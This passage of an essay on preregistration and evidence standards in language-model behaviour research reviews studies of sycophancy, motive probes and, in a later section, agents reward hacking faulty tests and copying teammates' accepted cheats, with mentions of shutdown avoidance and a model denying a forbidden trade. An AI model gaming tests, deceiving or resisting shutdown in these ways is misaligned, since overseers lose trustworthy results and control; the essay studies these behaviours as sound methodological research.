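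Following the original plan would have produced a registered result about the wrong thing, so replacing the sycophancy questions was clearly justified. But the change affects how much readers can rely on one result. Gringras had registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks, and only the one for sycophancy came true. The multi-agent scaffold raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points. Nothing suggests that he chose the new questions to get this result, but the addendum lets readers consider that possibility.

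Other errors occurred in running the experiment. The post reported that Gemini 3 Pro gave non-sycophantic answers only 6.0 percent of the time, but an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those questions, and Gringras removed these results from the analysis. The plan allowed scaffolded answers up to 2,048 tokens, but a configuration error limited them to 1,024. Under ReAct, 3.4 percent of Gemini's multiple-choice answers were unreadable. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice questions by 1.6 points if the unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

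Gringras lists nine departures from the registration. He later corrected four by following the plan, including giving ReAct its tools and using the judge model for refusals. The other five remain, including a different statistical model and the addition of Mistral. Without a registered plan to compare with the study, readers could not have noticed most of these departures.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* described the comparison of formats as a separately registered confirmation that had passed 18 checks without a failure. In the revision, Gringras classified it as exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection. He acknowledged that he could not show he had registered the pass criteria for several of the checks, and he stopped reporting an overall count of passes.

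Gringras had a conflict of interest because he built the experiment's software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. The software's prompts and answer formats may therefore suit Opus, and an Opus agent also did some of the scoring checks. Without Opus's results, the loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and remains highly significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Excluding those results doesn't correct for any influence Opus had on the software that tested the other five models. Gringras suggests repeating the experiment with software built using a different model.

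## Registering a study before the model exists

Gringras's registration let readers see where he had departed from his plan, but no registration can show that its author had not already run the study. Secret tests on people usually leave payment records and ethics paperwork, but someone who studies a released language model can try fifty prompts in an afternoon, register the one that worked and run it again. The second run will probably give a similar result, and the published data will truthfully be dated after the registration.

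A public registry makes a plan much harder to backdate, but it cannot rule out an earlier private run. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, uses "pre-registered" to refer to dated files in the project's own repository, which it describes as local records. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) deposited its plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, and published a digital fingerprint that would expose any later edit. It also described what its researchers knew when they froze the plan.

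### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their earlier runs along with the plan. Her registration template asks for the following.

| Entry | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of access, sampling settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Prompts | The complete text, including system messages and worked examples |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models they tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |
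| Analysis | Which analyses are confirmatory, with the main outcome, statistical test and decision rule |
| Judge model | Its version and prompt, and what happens if it refuses or if judges disagree |
| Exclusions | How they will treat malformed, refused or filtered answers |
| Robustness checks | Every prompt, model and setting they will compare, with a commitment to report them all |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

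The template also allows staged designs, in which researchers adjust a study after a pilot using rules they registered beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20 percent, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy is above 90 percent.

The pilot history addresses private searching most directly. Vaccaro thinks trying fifteen prompts before registering one is often legitimate, but that readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that produced the expected pattern.

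All this depends on honest reporting. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can lie on the form, but argues that an explicit false statement is riskier for them than saying nothing, especially if they also have to share their raw outputs.

### Whether a one-dollar experiment needs registering

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used language models as simulated people, giving them preferences or political views and observing their behavior in economic scenarios. They doubted that such experiments needed registration. In Vaccaro's summary, they argued that registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

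Their position has some force, because a skeptical reader can also rerun the experiment for about a dollar. If a finding depends on one odd wording, anyone who tries a few other wordings will discover this, whether or not the study was registered.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, since it lets researchers search through many setups with no sign of it in the paper. She compares such experiments with meta-analyses, which combine published results at almost no cost. Registration is now widely endorsed for meta-analyses even so, because they involve so many choices. She also doubts that readers will do the checking, since reviewers are short of time and anyone who reruns the published code repeats only the setup the researcher selected.

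Vaccaro is more convincing on this last point. Easy reruns also help critics search for a wording that removes an effect, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence unless the critic reports how many wordings they tried before it.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such a search can achieve. They repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They then compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. They distinguish two quantities:

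- the risk, which is the probability that a reasonable configuration chosen at random leads to a wrong conclusion;
- the feasibility, which is whether at least one reasonable configuration leads to a particular wrong conclusion.

An honest researcher who picked one configuration had an average risk of error of about 31 percent with the best models in the study and 50 percent with the smallest. A researcher who searched across configurations for a false positive could get one for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect.

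Careful prompting offered little protection, since the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in risk. Results near the threshold of statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration and reporting every combination tested. They also found that 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate near 10 percent, which suggests that checking against people can help even when nobody knows how many prompts the researcher tried.

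### Choosing a design for its expected result

Even researchers who have never run an experiment may know which design will favor them. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* uses the term "pre-hacking" for registering a design because the researchers expect it to give a publishable result. For example, a drug company can register a trial that compares its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects. Patients who notice side effects may then guess that they got the drug and report more benefit. The company can follow its registered plan exactly and still overestimate the drug's benefit.

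Maziarz's main concern is competition between research teams. Journals reward novelty, so each team has a reason to register a design slightly different from those already published. The field can then accumulate contradictory results even if every study is honest and fully registered. Teams studying language models could use private trial runs in place of the experience Maziarz describes, since they can measure what each design will produce.

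Reporting checklists are easier than registration, but they don't prevent searching either. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) lists 14 items that researchers should report, including the exact model version, the exact prompts, any human validation and any processing of the outputs. A panel of 68 experts rated the candidate items, and an enlarged panel of 80 then voted on them. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be included.

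The checklist would help a critic who wants to reproduce a setup or find a fault in it. None of the 14 items covers how many prompts the researchers tried. Comparisons with other models and the reasons for the prompt's design did not get enough votes, so they are optional. Researchers can also complete the whole list after seeing their results.

### Committing to the next release

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol to reduce p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Researchers develop their setup on existing models, then register it with a description of the future models they will accept. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration, so they could not have used that model to choose their prompts.

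The description of eligible models has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies, so that researchers cannot reject an inconvenient one by inventing a requirement later. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid answers. Researchers should also say what they will do if a developer releases a new family.

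Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which any positive finding is false. In the first, a researcher wants to show that AI wrote many of 100 peer reviews. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had capable chatbots, so the true figure is presumably 0 percent. In the second, a researcher wants to show that an intervention made people eat less. A model reads each person's food logs for two consecutive days and decides which day had fewer calories. No intervention took place, and the second day had fewer calories in 50 percent of all 9,161 pairs and in 49 of the 100 pairs used.

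The study used 11 configurations and 20 models from four developers. Some configurations contained leading language, such as a suggestion that polished wording may indicate AI. Others added worked examples, changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as hacking a model if the model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53 percent of the food logs.

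Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration c hacks model m, and 0 otherwise. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that do not recur on the next released model with valid answers:

mitigation rate = number of cases with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0 ÷ number of cases with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food logs |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results | 197 | 184 |
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
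| Hacks that did not recur | 17 | 32 |
| Mitigation rate | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first model to qualify was Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before the registration, one on the reviews and six on the food logs. Six of the seven failed to hack Grok 4.20.

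### How often chance would give the same result

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a false finding would disappear by chance. If every answer about the food logs were an independent coin flip, 100 flips would produce 53 or more heads about 31 percent of the time. A configuration that had reached 53 percent on one model would therefore fall short on the next about 69 percent of the time, even though the prompt influenced neither model. The observed rate of 72.7 percent is close to that, and its confidence interval easily includes 69 percent.

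The registered result is also unsurprising on this assumption. Five of the six food-log hacks did not recur, and at least five would fail to recur by chance alone about 40 percent of the time.

The models did not answer at random, and only 24 percent of their food-log results reached the 53 percent threshold. Results from a model that is usually right vary less than coin flips, because answering every one of these pairs correctly always gives 49 percent. A model that was right 80 percent of the time and erred equally in both directions would reach 53 percent about 22 percent of the time.

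Thomas and colleagues published the result for every model and configuration, so readers can calculate whether an earlier hack predicts a later one.

| Share of results that were hacks on the next model | Peer reviews | Food logs |
|---|---|---|
| If the configuration had hacked the previous model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| If it had not | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

Knowing that a configuration had worked before gave a researcher almost no advantage on the food logs, possibly because the configurations had little influence there to begin with. On the reviews, configurations that had worked before were more than twice as likely to work again. Four of the six recurrences came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once, a format that appears to have misled several models in a row. The protocol protects less against a bias that successive models share.

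The 53 percent threshold is also a lenient standard for calling a result a "hack". Thomas and colleagues chose it to detect small shifts, and note that a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would require 59 percent. Only two of the 184 food-log results reached 59 percent, so hardly any of the 44 hacks would have been statistically significant in a published study. Coin flips would have produced about eight such results. The mitigation rate stays high at most other thresholds, but a stricter threshold also makes a hack less likely to recur by chance.

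A better test would compare the next model with the same model on new food logs. If hacks disappeared equally often in both cases, new data would be enough. Thomas and colleagues did not report this comparison for false findings, but two pairs of configurations nearly repeat the study on the same model and logs. One configuration in each pair restricts the model to its most probable tokens. This should make no difference at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token. Of the 15 hacks in these configurations with a usable partner, 10 also occurred in the partner, compared with 12 of 44 on the next model. Repeating a study on the same model and data is therefore a weak check, and changing the model is a stronger one. It is unknown whether changing the data would be as strong a check as changing the model.

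### What commitment achieved

The same results support a more modest argument for the protocol, because they show how much a researcher gains from being able to search. On the food logs, 15 of the 18 usable models were hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who could try every configuration would have succeeded with 83 percent of the models, while one who had committed to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have succeeded 27 percent of the time. On the reviews, the figures are 63 and 26 percent. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, a researcher who has to commit faces something closer to the risk and can no longer exploit feasibility.

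In reply to the suggestion that researchers could wait and use a newer model, Thomas and colleagues similarly argue that waiting helps only if the researcher has already committed to a setup. Four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

They also considered researchers who strategically register either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that has hacked the most models so far. The mitigation rate remained at least 60 percent under both strategies. It was at least 50 percent when they considered each developer's models separately, although these samples were small.

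A researcher could also secretly register several configurations and report only the one that succeeded. If each had an independent 27 percent chance of success, five registrations would produce at least one success 79 percent of the time. Registries make this harder. According to the methods blog Data Colada, the registry AsPredicted flags registrations that are too similar and links similar ones submitted within days of each other. Thomas and colleagues add that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Someone who used several registries or colleagues' accounts might still escape notice.

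A protocol that suppressed every finding would have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues also checked whether theirs preserves real effects. They resampled the food logs so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95 percent of pairs, then counted how often an effect detected on one model was detected again on the next. For comparison, they measured the same model again on resampled logs. The two detection rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size. This is encouraging, but showing that any loss in detection is negligible would require an equivalence test like the one Gringras used. The check also used the 53 percent threshold, which is easy to reach, so we can infer little from it about power in a conventional significance test.

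### When a model counts as released

Thomas and colleagues wrote that the later models did not exist when they registered the study, but this is doubtful for Grok 4.20. *Release Notes* (2026), from SpaceXSI, the developer that the study calls xAI, records that the model went live on the company's own interface on March 10, fifteen days before the registration. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* gives March 31 as the release date. Thomas and colleagues ran their models through OpenRouter, and their rules required eligible models to be listed there.

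There is no sign that the researchers tried Grok 4.20 early, and the date makes no difference to their conclusion. If Grok 4.20 had been ineligible, the first qualifying model would have been Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the seven hacks recurred on it. The seven hacks came from GPT 5.4, which appeared shortly before the registration and was not among the pilot models listed there. Starting from GPT 5.3 instead gives five hacks, none of which recurred on Grok 4.20.

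A less scrupulous researcher could test a model on the developer's interface and then register the study before another service listed the model. A registration should therefore define release as the first date on which anyone outside the developer could use the model. This definition would not cover employees or testers with early access, who would have to declare that access.

### Blaming the new model

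The protocol was designed to limit an experimenter's search, but it also gives critics of a result a new objection. Suppose supporters of the deference account register a prediction that the next model will change at least 40 percent of its correct answers when a user contradicts it, and the new model changes 6 percent. The supporters can say that the developer trained the new model differently and that their account still explains the older models.

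An explanation of one model's behavior may not apply to its successor. In Gringras's study, the same scaffold made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so, and a wording stopped some models from avoiding shutdown but not others.

The protocol adds an auxiliary assumption, that the account covers the new model. In the invented experiment, a reader who gave the deference account a prior probability of 0.6, and a probability of 0.9 that the setup was sound, ended with a probability of about 0.17 for the account after the failed prediction. If the reader also thinks there is only a 0.8 probability that the account covers the new model, the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions hold falls to 0.72. With the other numbers unchanged, the account's probability after the failure is about 0.31 instead of 0.17. A failed prediction is therefore weaker evidence against the account when it concerns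 a new model than when it concerns the model the account was meant to explain.

Researchers can reduce this problem when they write the list of eligible models. Thomas and colleagues use the list to control quality, but supporters of an account could also use it to state which models the account covers. They might require that a model answer the original questions correctly and consistently before anyone contradicts it. Once they publicly agree that any model meeting these conditions is a fair test, they cannot easily exclude one. Critics would have to accept the conditions too, or they could dismiss a result that supports the account by excluding the model.

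It would also help to run the registered setup on the older model at the same time, with questions that neither side has used before. If the prediction fails on both models, its supporters cannot blame the new one alone. If it succeeds on the old model but fails on the new one, they have to explain why the models differ.

If the prediction succeeds on the new model, the experimenter can't have tuned the prompt to that model, but a fault in the setup could still explain the result, because the protocol reuses the same setup. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold withheld the answer options from its workers with every model. If he had registered it for the next release, the new model's score would probably have fallen too, and the drop would have looked like confirmation.

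## Competing explanations registered in advance: two studies from November 2026

Repeating an experiment on a new model does not reveal a fault in a setup that stays the same, so researchers have to test suspected faults separately. Two studies from November 2026 did this in registered experiments. One compared a language model's stated ratings with a reading of its internal activity. The other varied parts of the setup that might explain the result, including a single sentence of the instructions.

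### Whether a model withholds malice or never infers it

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about whistleblowing. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. He either keeps quiet or reports it to the compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. People in an earlier study had rated from 1 to 6 how much he was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm.

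When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the open model Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower, and his intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Nine other models gave similarly charitable ratings. For each pair of motives, two accounts predict the same ratings but different internal readings.

| Motives | Account | Predicted rating |
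|---|---|---|
| Duty and concern for others | The model represents the motive and reports what it represents | Equal to the internal reading |
| Duty and concern for others | The model adds virtue when it answers | Above the internal reading |
| Self-interest and intent to harm | The model represents little of the motive and reports that | Equal to the internal reading |
| Self-interest and intent to harm | The model represents the motive but withholds it | Below the internal reading |

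Wu and Shi got the internal readings by training a linear probe for each motive, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that a neighbor keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does so because the lease forbids pets, because the dog is alone all day, because he wants the neighbor's larger flat, or because he and the neighbor had argued.

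Wu and Shi applied the probes at the point where the model was about to give its rating. They took the rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits 1 to 6, then put both measures on one scale:

position = (score − average for texts stating the opposite motive) ÷ (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite).

Duty is paired with its opposite, intent to harm, and concern for others with self-interest. If the model's average rating is 1.5 for texts stating the opposite motive and 4.0 for texts stating the motive itself, a rating of 2.0 is rescaled to 0.2.

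The registered decision rule used two conditions, reports to the compliance office and reports to the authorities. The results would support one of the two accounts only if the 95 percent intervals for the difference between rating and internal reading fit that account's prediction in both conditions.

| Motive | Report to | Internal reading | Rating | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
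| Duty | Compliance office | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Concern for others | Compliance office | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Self-interest | Compliance office | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.20 to 0.15 |
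| Intent to harm | Compliance office | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.12 to 0.06 |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.15 to 0.06 |

By this rule, the model adds duty and concern when it answers, but does not withhold self-interest or malice.

### Checking that the probes could detect a motive

A low reading for malice means little if the probe cannot detect it, so Wu and Shi added a sentence to the story saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. The internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating also rose. A subtler sentence, which only gave him a reason for resentment, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

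The model also named malice freely when the story included a grudge. Asked to complete a sentence about why a similar whistleblower had acted, it mentioned a wish to harm in at most 1 percent of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's. With a grudge in the story, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. The model therefore has no general inhibition against naming malice, although it could still have one that applies only when the story gives no motive.

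Other controls were less successful. A sentence about a rivalry for a promotion raised the rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The model evidently responded to the rivalry, but the probe did not detect this. When the story included an explicit statement that Dr Bauer wanted to protect patients, the model gave no numerical rating in the version where he went to the authorities. The check on concern for others is therefore missing in one of the two deciding conditions.

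### What an opponent could still blame

The probe's failure to detect rivalry is also a problem for the findings about virtue. If a rating can rise while the probe's reading stays level, a rating above the reading may show only that the probe has missed something. Wu and Shi partly answer this objection for duty. When the story stated that Dr Bauer acted from duty, the probe's reading rose clearly above its original level, while the rating, already very high, rose less. They acknowledge that a reading near zero shows only that this particular probe detected no signal.

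Probes can also respond to the wrong feature of a text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehavior by AI, tested two published deception probes on harmless text. The probes flagged deception in 87 to 100 percent of cases where a model was being openly sarcastic or an actor was rehearsing a line. Wu and Shi guarded against some such errors by checking that an irrelevant sentence, or a sentence denying malice, did not set off their malice probe. But when they pushed the model's activity along the direction the probe uses, the rating hardly changed until the push was large enough to stop the model from answering. Pushing along a different direction, the average difference between texts stating opposite motives, changed the ratings smoothly for most motives. The probe may therefore detect a trace of the motive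 that the model does not use when it answers.

The result for intent to harm also depends on how the intervals are calculated. Wu and Shi redrew the 70 events at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, refitted the probe each time, and used the middle 95 percent of the resulting differences as the interval. An estimate normally lies well inside such an interval, but here it lies at the bottom edge in both conditions. Another standard method treats this shift as bias and corrects it by reflecting the interval around the estimate, which would give about −0.30 to −0.12 for the compliance office and −0.36 to −0.15 for the authorities. Both intervals are entirely below zero, so the same rule would have supported the account that the model withholds malice.

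It is unclear which interval is more accurate, because the repeated events may distort the refitted probe. The difference is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the original rating scale, a good part of the gap between the model and people. Unlike Gringras's registration, the rule sets no margin for a negligible difference, so "no difference" means only that the interval includes zero.

Wu and Shi registered their resampling procedure only after running a pilot, and the final results were within 0.02 of the pilot's. The final run used the same model, story and probes, and changed only the ages, genders and student status of the simulated respondents, which hardly affect the ratings. Wu and Shi therefore had good reason to expect the result when they registered the procedure, although registration did keep them from changing the analysis afterwards.

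They also list their departures from an earlier registration, which covered only intent to harm. After a first analysis, they switched from resampling respondents to resampling events. This is a better choice, because the probe depends on a small set of events, but it also affected the conclusion. The intervals from resampling respondents extend at most 0.02 on either side and would have excluded zero. In the later registration, they left only the number of resamples open.

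A second wording of the survey gave the same result for intent to harm, but Wu and Shi did not test it on the other three motives. They also examined the internal activity of only one instruction-tuned model, Gemma. Several of the other charitable models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have public weights, so a critic who attributes the result to the choice of Gemma can run the same test on them.

### One sentence in the instructions

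*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents learn from one another to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

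Vaid ran 17 registered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of the model gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. This looked like an effect of belonging to a team.

But the team instructions also said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and a critic could later have attributed the results to that sentence. Vaid tested this explanation by giving the sentence to agents working alone and removing it from the instructions for teams.

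| | With the acceptance sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone | 30 of 68 cheated | 4 of 60 cheated |
| Team agents with an empty record | 133 of 408 cheated | 4 of 68 cheated |

The new experiment compared two groups that differed in two ways. One worked alone with the sentence (30 of 68), and the other worked in a team without it (4 of 68). The other two cells come from the two earlier experiments, which used slightly different sets of problems. Together, the four cells suggest that the sentence caused most of the early cheating and that being in a team made little difference.

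In later experiments, the record included a planted teammate's cheat, marked as accepted. Vaid then removed the markings and the sentence to see which mattered.

| Record containing a teammate's cheat | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Acceptance labels and acceptance sentence | 81 of 84 |
| No labels | 74 of 84 |
| No sentence | 68 of 84 |
| Neither, in a separate experiment | 54 of 84 |

The result even depended on who wrote the planted code. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Researchers who had planted only human-written code could have concluded that cheating hardly spreads.

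The agents might also have cheated because they trusted the faulty test. If so, they were following what they took to be the specification, much as Gemini may have mistaken a shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. To check this, Vaid added a note to the record that the test was faulty. Cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent in gpt-5.6-luna. Confusion about the test could therefore explain about half of the cheating in the first two models, but little of it in gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied most of the data.

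### Why permission and method both survive

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating. An accepted cheat may act as permission by showing what the group or the grader tolerates. It may also supply a method by showing code that passes a test honest code cannot pass.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. The acceptance sentence made agents cheat even when they had no example to copy, which the method explanation does not predict. Agents also often copied cheats that nobody had approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Showing a cheat to agents working alone, without saying where it came from, also raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

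A rough calculation suggests that both contribute. The odds of cheating are 4 to 56 for an agent working alone. They are about 11 times as high (30 to 38) with the acceptance sentence alone, and about 25 times as high (54 to 30) with an unmarked cheat in the record. If the two effects multiply, an agent exposed to both should cheat about 95 percent of the time. The observed rate was 81 of 84, or 96 percent. The figures come from different experiments, and Vaid did not register this comparison as a test, but the agreement shows that the explanations could both be correct.

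Vaid regards the experiments with labels as the better evidence for the permission explanation. But in most of them, "accepted" meant that the code had passed the visible tests, and "rejected" meant that it had not. A "rejected" label therefore suggests both disapproval and that the method does not work, so both explanations predict less copying. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. This result separates the explanations better, since the code had evidently passed at first. It supports the permission explanation, although the mention of a penalty may have deterred agents for a different reason.

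Vaid also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, the probe read 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without labels. The intervals overlap considerably, so this comparison adds little evidence.

Another result fits neither explanation well. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, while none of those with an empty record did. The first group had seen no cheating and no approval, but may have learned that honest work would fail.

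The results also vary between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may therefore depend on both the setting and the version.

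### Listing alternative explanations first

A researcher who tests only a favored explanation and its main rival can miss a third. Gupta and colleagues propose a checklist for studies of behavior such as deception or self-preservation. Before the experiment, researchers write down two to five other explanations that could account for the same behavior, such as role-play, confusion or a loss of ability. Afterwards, they test each one and report which remain plausible.

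The paper demonstrates this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it misbehave much more widely. One alternative explanation is that any unusual training can weaken a model's safeguards. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless statements of unpopular taste in art. After this training, about 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were classified as misaligned. A similar rate after harmful training would be little evidence that the harmful content was responsible.

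In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) shows how to derive a test from a competing explanation. Suppose a model makes a forbidden trade in a simulated stock market and then denies it. The model may be protecting its gains, or it may tend to give false reports in general. The experimenter can compare how often the model falsely denies a trade with how often it falsely confesses to one when it made none. Only the denials protect gains, so a model that lies to protect them should produce more false denials than false confessions.

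Gupta and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that a behavior occurs, that it has harmful effects, or that a particular cause produces it. They cite the shutdown dispute as a case where the evidence for the behavior was stronger than the evidence for self-preservation as its cause. One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could delay action against a serious risk. Gupta and colleagues answer that evidence of the behavior alone can justify monitoring and further tests, as long as nobody presents it as proof of a motive.

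The checklist would not settle every argument, since the experimenter still decides which alternatives are plausible and how to test them. Wu and Shi stated the rival accounts fairly, but they designed the probe themselves. Vaid recorded a prediction interval for each hypothesis before each experiment, but kept these in the project's own repository, which is to become public only when the article is published. No opponent had agreed to either study's setup. *Keep your enemies close*, a paper on behavioral science, argues that registration and similar reforms cannot stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their theories. It recommends adversarial collaboration, which the supporters and critics of facial feedback used.

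### A sketch of a joint registration

A similar agreement could work for language models. Some journals already have a suitable format. The Association for Psychological Science's *Call for Papers*, for example, invites registered reports in which proponents and opponents both accept the methods. Language models add a difficulty because there are many possible wordings, so the two sides would have to specify in their joint registration which wordings count.

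Suppose supporters of the deference and uncertainty accounts had jointly registered the invented experiment, in which a user contradicts a model's correct answers. Each side would have proposed wordings for the contradiction, said which wordings it accepted as tests of the shared question, and predicted the result for those.

| Contradiction | Nominated by | Deference supporters predict | Uncertainty supporters predict |
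|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the answer is B." | Deference | At least 40% changed | Under 10% changed |
| "That's wrong. It's B." | Uncertainty | At least 40% changed | Under 10% changed |
| "My textbook says it's B." | Deference | At least 40% changed | No prediction, because a textbook is evidence |
| "Could it be B?" | Uncertainty | No prediction, because it is too mild | Under 10% changed |

The researchers use only the wordings that both sides accept to decide between the accounts. They also run the other two wordings, but report them separately as different questions. Palisade and DeepMind had not agreed on which prompts tested the same question.

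The decision rule has to cover every possible result. As in Wu and Shi's study, the sides could agree that an account gains support only if its prediction holds for both shared wordings, and that any other pattern supports neither account. They must also specify whether the observed rate or its whole confidence interval has to meet the threshold. If a model changes 12 of 200 answers, the rate is 6 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The uncertainty account would pass if only the rate had to meet the threshold, but would narrowly fail if the whole interval did. With the same rate on 400 questions, it would pass under either rule.

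Next, each side states which objections it gives up. The original experiment left the deference supporters three easy ones.

| Objection | What the sides agree on beforehand |
|---|---|
| The contradiction was too mild | Both shared wordings are forceful enough |
| Instructions to be accurate prevented the effect | Half of the conversations omit those instructions, and the prediction covers both halves |
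| The scoring missed replies such as "it could well be B" | Such replies count as changed, and two people check 100 replies against the program |

If the prediction then failed, supporters of the deference explanation could no longer use any of these to dismiss the result. They could also register how much they trust the setup, so that they would need new evidence to justify trusting it less afterwards.

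Nobody can foresee every fault, so both sides should still be able to raise new objections. For example, a provider might change the model halfway through the experiment, or a program might delete part of the prompt. A reasonable condition is that a new objection must come with a test that could show it to be wrong, and that both sides predict the result before running the test.

A joint registration leaves a loophole if either side can revise its auxiliary claims after seeing the result. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system in which language model agents argue for three rival theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents propose experiments that would separate the theories, and the system records their predictions before running the most informative one.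 In simulations with noise-free data, the system always identified the theory that had generated the data. But the agents may revise their auxiliary claims after each result, which is sensible when the aim is to improve a theory over many rounds but would let the losing side explain away the result of a single decisive test.

Experience in other fields suggests that such agreements are possible but slow. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary projects, often because of long discussions about methods, though serious conflicts were rare. One participant valued having to justify each choice, because it exposed choices that another team would consider arbitrary. Few participants abandoned their theories, but many understood better when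 each side was right. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, since nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied.

A joint registration also binds only the people who sign it. An outsider could still propose a fifth wording and claim it is the only fair test. The signatories could add it to the next round if the outsider first predicts the result and says what a failed prediction would mean.

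## What the safeguards cost: a small prompt study and two strict registrations

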